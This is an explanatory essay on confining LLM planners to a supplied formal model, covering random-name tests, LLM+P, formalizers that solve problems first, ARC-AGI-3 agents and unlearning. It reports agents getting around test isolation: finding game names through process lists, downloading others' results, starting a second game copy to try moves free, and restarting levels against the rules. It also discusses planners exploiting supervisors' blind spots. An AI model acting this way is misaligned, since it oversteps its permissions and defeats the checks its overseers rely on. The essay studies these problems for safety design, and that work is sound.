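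Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar increase for a smaller model, QwQ-32B, whose successful solutions to Mystery Blocksworld typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for ordinary Blocksworld. These models can work out what an unfamiliar action does from its formal description, but they take longer to do so.

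### Names and rules that contradict common knowledge

If the supplied model defines "attack" as picking up a block, the definition conflicts with the word's usual meaning, a conflict that doesn't arise when the action is named with a random string. *EvoPlan* (2026) tests misleading words and random strings separately on Blocksworld. Language models that wrote plans directly solved no tasks in either case. The table shows that stronger language models fail less completely on random strings.

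EvoPlan combines a language model with formal planning methods, and it recovered most of the lost performance. Misleading words were harder for Qwen3-32B than gibberish and made it reason for longer. With that model, EvoPlan passed an earlier system's score of 70% only after the researchers allowed more reasoning per call. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached that level with a lower reasoning limit. A conflict with common knowledge can therefore slow a model down without making the task impossible.

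Changing a rule while keeping the familiar names would be a stricter test. Suppose the supplied model lets the robot pull out the bottom block of a ten-block tower, which ordinary Blocksworld forbids. A language model that relies on the usual rules will first remove the other nine blocks, which takes 18 unnecessary actions. The validator will accept this plan because the new rule still allows the longer method. To detect the old rule's influence, an auditor would therefore have to compare the plan's length with that of the shortest valid plan.

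### What a smaller gap shows

The shrinking gap between normal and random names shows that the newest models can plan without relying on what the names mean. But they may still use outside knowledge by recognizing a familiar task from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, even though every name was random.

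Recognition doesn't seem to explain the model's success. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks both in the four domains it recognized (97, down from 104) and in the other four (134, down from 141), so it can evidently plan in domains it doesn't recognize. But hiding the names doesn't hide what a task is about. A grid with obstacles, a start and a penalized cell may lead a language model to use what it learned about warehouses, whatever the cells are called.

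Counts of solved tasks also don't record which plan the model chose. A language model that switches between equally good routes when a cell is renamed "forklift_crossing" would score 100% with either set of names. To detect the switch, an auditor needs the renaming test described earlier, which compares the plans themselves, and has to repeat it over many runs because results vary by chance. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names and only 35 with normal ones.

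*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) presents a stronger test of this kind, which tries to separate a task's structural difficulty from the meaning of its names. It replaces "stack" with "act3" and "on" with "pred7", and doesn't tell the model that the names have changed. But no test of this design can measure what the model would do with knowledge that depends only on structure.

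The strict filter described earlier, which accepts only one plan, would remove the language model's influence over the choice. But someone must then prove which plan that is, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at optimal planning. The language model adds nothing if a classical planner can both find the plan and prove it is the right one.

### LLM+P: the language model translates and a planner searches

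*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarizes how LLM+P works. People supply a formal description of the available actions. A language model translates a natural-language description of the starting situation and the goal into the same formal language, and a classical planner finds the plan. An auditor can check the classical planner's work with the logs and certificates described earlier.

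These checks show that the plan follows from the translated file, but the file may not match what people wrote. Suppose an engineer describes the full warehouse in English, and the planner always returns the alphabetically first of the lowest-cost routes. A faithful translation gives a route that starts "right, up, up, up". If the language model sets the penalty for the bottom cell of column 2 to 2 instead of 1, perhaps because forklifts often use such places, the cost of that route rises from 10 to 11. The planner then returns a route that starts "up, right", whose cost is still 10. It can issue a valid certificate for this route even though outside knowledge changed the choice.

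In this example, anyone who compares the file with the description will notice the extra point. English descriptions often leave more room for interpretation. If the engineer writes "avoid the ramp if possible", the language model has to rely on general knowledge to choose a number. Once people have read and approved the file, a planner with a fixed tie-breaking rule is confined to it. The reviewers are responsible for judging whether the file contains anything it shouldn't.

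### Translators that solve the problem first

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined what language models do when their only job is to translate problems into formal programs. They used three models and 400 problems about scheduling meetings, planning visits across a city, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. They instructed the models to let the program find the answer. Some programs were in formal languages for planners or constraint solvers, and others were in Python.

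In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the model began solving the problem in its reasoning before it wrote the program. Most of this work had no effect, because the program searched for the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran had inherited something from the model's own answer:

- 47 simply printed the answer.
- 88 searched, but with some of the decisions already fixed.
- 28 searched under all the constraints, but in an order or with a tie-breaking rule that led to the answer the model had already chosen.

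The last group matters most for information confinement. In these programs, the language model had steered a valid search towards one result, as the engineer did by making a search try "up" before "right" to suit the forklifts. The usual test checks only whether the output is correct, so it can't reveal this steering, and all 26 programs that printed a correct answer passed.

The results were better in the setting closest to LLM+P, where the model wrote PDDL for Blocksworld and a classical planner searched for a plan. The model did some solving in 51% of those attempts, but this took up only about 4% of its reasoning on average. This may be partly because the prompt already contained the formal description of the start and goal.

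Amonkar and colleagues then tried to stop the behaviour with warnings in the prompt, which reduced the share of reasoning spent on solving by only about a quarter. In the city-visits problems, the warnings almost stopped one model from writing programs that just printed an answer, but some of its programs still used an order for visiting people that the model had worked out beforehand.

Hiding the specific values worked much better. The researchers replaced each time, place and person with a placeholder such as "T1" or "Person1", and the program received the real values only when it ran. This cut the amount of solving by 97% without lowering accuracy. They tested it with two models on the two kinds of scheduling problem, but not with PDDL.

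The warehouse could use the same method. The language model would write general rules, such as "entering a cell incurs that cell's penalty", and an ordinary program would insert the twenty entries from the engineers' grid. The language model would have no information about which cell is the ramp, so it couldn't tailor the file to this building. It could still write a general bias into the rules, such as favoring routes near walls, but reviewers would need to check those rules only once for all grids.

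### Agents that write a model and a planner

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, chooses an action and sees the next grid. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal, and scores more for finishing levels in fewer actions. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, give the score for a completed level as 100 × (h/a)², capped at 115, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the player's number of actions. An agent that needs 80 actions where the baseline is 60 therefore gets about 56 points. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100.

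The games have no supplied model, so they can't test confinement directly. But they can show whether instructions keep a language model's planning inside an explicit model that it has written itself. The system in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, described earlier, wrote such a model as a program and finished 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5. Two months later, Rodionov separated that system's components by comparing four variants:

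- The textual variant has to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable variant also has to maintain a program that simulates the game and plans moves.
- The simplification variant adds repeated requests to make that program simpler and more general.
- The verification variant adds a fixed structure for the program and tools that check whether it reproduces every recorded frame exactly.

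The instructions for the verification variant state that "pathfinding or planning done outside the explicit world model is not acceptable", but nothing enforces this. In every variant, the agent has a shell, Python and the program that sends moves to the game, so it can choose moves by any method. The supervising program checks only the agent's progress through the game, not how it chose its moves. The agents also occasionally broke a much simpler rule against restarting a level themselves.

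The table gives the average scores on the 25 public games. Rodionov ran only two of the variants with GPT-5.6 Sol, on a slightly updated version of the system.

| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
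| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not run | not run | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not run | not run | 98.8 |

The verification variant always came first, sometimes narrowly, but a better language model usually mattered more than the choice of variant. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels in the textual variant, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This shows that a strong agent doesn't need a lasting executable model that somebody could audit. GPT-5.6 Sol may still have relied on code, since it could write short programs.

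Tests of the latest models confirm this. Lehmann and colleagues ran four of them in November 2026 without requiring a world model, and their average scores on the public games were between 98.9 and 100. Those games were public before the models came out, so they may have been in the training data. However, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on 55 games that ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, doesn't publish. In that test, the software around the model preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

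### A model in the workspace may not be the one in use

The *Tycho* experiments give good reason to doubt that an agent with an accurate world model among its files actually plans with it. Lehmann and colleagues compared two kinds of agent, both using Claude Opus 4.8. One kind could request a world model when it wanted one, and the other had a model that the system repaired automatically after each failed prediction. The repaired models predicted 88% of the tested moves correctly, against 16% for the requested models. Yet the agents that requested their models scored higher, 88.5 against 83.1, so much of their good play must have come from reasoning outside the world model.

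How much agents use such programs also varies with the model and the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra's actions matched plans from the built-in planner 79% of the time when the system repaired its world model automatically, but only 4% of the time when the agent maintained the world model itself. Two recent Claude models, when free to choose, obtained only one plan from the built-in planner in 300 games. They also wrote some search programs of their own, which the researchers didn't count.

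Even 79% agreement does not by itself show that the program determines the agent's moves, because the planner and the language model work from the same observations and may arrive at the same move independently. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to alter the program secretly and check whether the agent's moves change to match.

### Outside information and familiar games

Coding agents can also look for information that nobody meant to give them. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* reports this in early versions of the test system. The prompt omitted the game's name, but an agent could find it by listing the programs running on the machine, and could also search the web. One agent appears to have downloaded a published record of somebody's results. Another appears to have started a second copy of its game, where it could try moves without using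 up its actions. Agents with fewer instructions were more likely to do such things.

Rodionov removed the game's name from everything the agent could read, blocked internet access except to the services that run the language model, and changed the game so that it doesn't allow a second copy. The reported scores come from this safer version. These changes close the channels he had found, but he doesn't think they would necessarily stop an agent that tries hard to get around them. Such an agent might change its own configuration to turn web search back on, though he hasn't seen one do this.

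Isolation can't keep out knowledge already in the weights. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 game replays together with the models' written reasoning. At the time, both models scored below 1% on the unpublished games. In some cases, the agent treated the new game as a familiar one and carried over ideas that didn't apply. In others, it correctly noticed what one action did but drew the wrong general rule, or finished a level without learning anything it could use on the next.

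These agents received no rules, so only their own observations could correct the mistaken analogy. A planner with a written model has better evidence and should make this mistake less often. But the analysis could find the mistake only when the agent's reasoning mentioned the analogy. Amonkar and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer, so a model may have used its knowledge of another game even if the trace never mentions one.

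### Removing tools

Taking away the shell, the internet and any cameras stops a language model from receiving new facts while it plans. If its only input is the supplied model and its weights don't change, it has no information about which door the supervisor is standing at today. At least one language model can still plan well without tools. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues that allowed none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more tasks than the best classical planner, though every other language model they tested solved fewer.

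This achieves only the weaker version of information confinement, which doesn't cover information acquired in training. A harmful plan may require only general knowledge. Even without a camera, a planner can use information from training, such as that people tend to overlook slow robots, or that supervisors usually check the start and end of a route more carefully than the middle.

### Letting only an external planner choose actions

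In a stronger design, the language model may draft the formal model, but people approve the draft, and a separate planner with a fixed tie-breaking rule chooses the actions. The robot accepts actions only from that planner. If the planner finds an optimal plan and issues a certificate, both validity and information confinement hold relative to the approved model.

Designers need to be careful about what they accept as part of the planning model. In *Tycho*, the agent's program can include its own heuristic, a list of actions worth considering, and a custom planner. Any of these would let the language model choose the plan, for example by offering the search only one action at each step. A safe version would accept only states, actions, effects, costs and a goal, in a format that cannot express search instructions.

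Replay checks help catch a wrong model, but they cover only recorded situations. A model could reproduce every recorded move and still contain a false rule about a cell the robot has never visited. The planner might avoid that cell forever because of the rule, so no new recording would expose the error.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained network so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge. Developers might try to remove all of a planner's knowledge about supervisors. The experiments described earlier show why this is difficult: a model can infer removed facts from other sources, a skill that seems to have been removed can remain where tests miss it, and a little retraining can bring out an ability the network doesn't normally show.

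Knowledge about supervisors is harder to remove than knowledge of a novel, because it is spread through a great deal of ordinary writing about work, trust and authority. Removing all of it would probably also make the model worse at following instructions, while a model that had lost only the word "supervisor" could still reason about "whoever might switch this off". Unlearning may make misuse of such knowledge less likely, so it has some value as an extra precaution. But it can't serve as evidence of confinement, because developers couldn't verify that it had worked.

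### Training on formal data alone

If developers train a network from scratch on program-generated formal problems, the data-processing bound described earlier limits what the network can know about the world. The network would not be a pretrained language model in the usual sense, even with the same architecture. It couldn't read an engineer's English description, so somebody else would have to write the PDDL.

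The data must also be as formal as they seem. A library of computer-checked proofs contains theorem names and comments in English, which are easy to remove. But mathematicians chose its topics, and their choices carry some information about people, though much less than a single web page about office life might. Random problems avoid this, but training on them may be less useful.

The main drawback is a loss of generality. Networks trained this way can match good classical planners in their training domains, but the strictest design described earlier, GADAR, solved only 22.6% of tasks in new domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 tasks (64%) with random names, including most of those in Childsnack and Spanner, two domains it never identified in its reasoning. The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that broad pretraining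 helps with unfamiliar planning problems. Nobody has yet shown that purely formal training can produce the same ability.

### How much confinement is realistic

A sceptic can argue that confinement conflicts with how the best systems now work. Language models start solving problems when their instructions tell them only to translate. They recognize familiar puzzles behind random names, and they play unfamiliar games almost perfectly without an explicit world model. As they improve, the part of their reasoning that anyone can inspect becomes less necessary. Inspectable models also cost more, so a company under pressure to save money would be tempted to drop them. At maximum effort, Rodionov's verification variant used more than three times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual one.

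Confinement may be achievable because it has to hold only for the system that chooses the actions, not for everything that helped to build it. People accept a warehouse grid written by a human engineer, even though she knows about supervisors. A language model can fill the same role if people check its work and a simple planner chooses the actions. The experiments also suggest that changing the design works much better than giving instructions. Warnings removed about a quarter of the unwanted solving, while hiding the values removed nearly all of it without reducing accuracy. In Rodionov's comparisons, the variant with the most carefully checked model always scored highest, so an explicit model needn't make a planner worse.

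When a language model chooses the actions itself, no current method can show that its plans are free of outside knowledge, and tests with random names fall far short of showing it. The case for confinement is more convincing when the language model only drafts the formal model, but it depends on whether reviewers can understand what they approve. For a problem with twenty cells and four moves, they can compare every number with the original description in a few minutes. A draft for a chemical plant might run to thousands of rules, many of which only a specialist could judge, and the reviewers would probably want a language model to help them read it.
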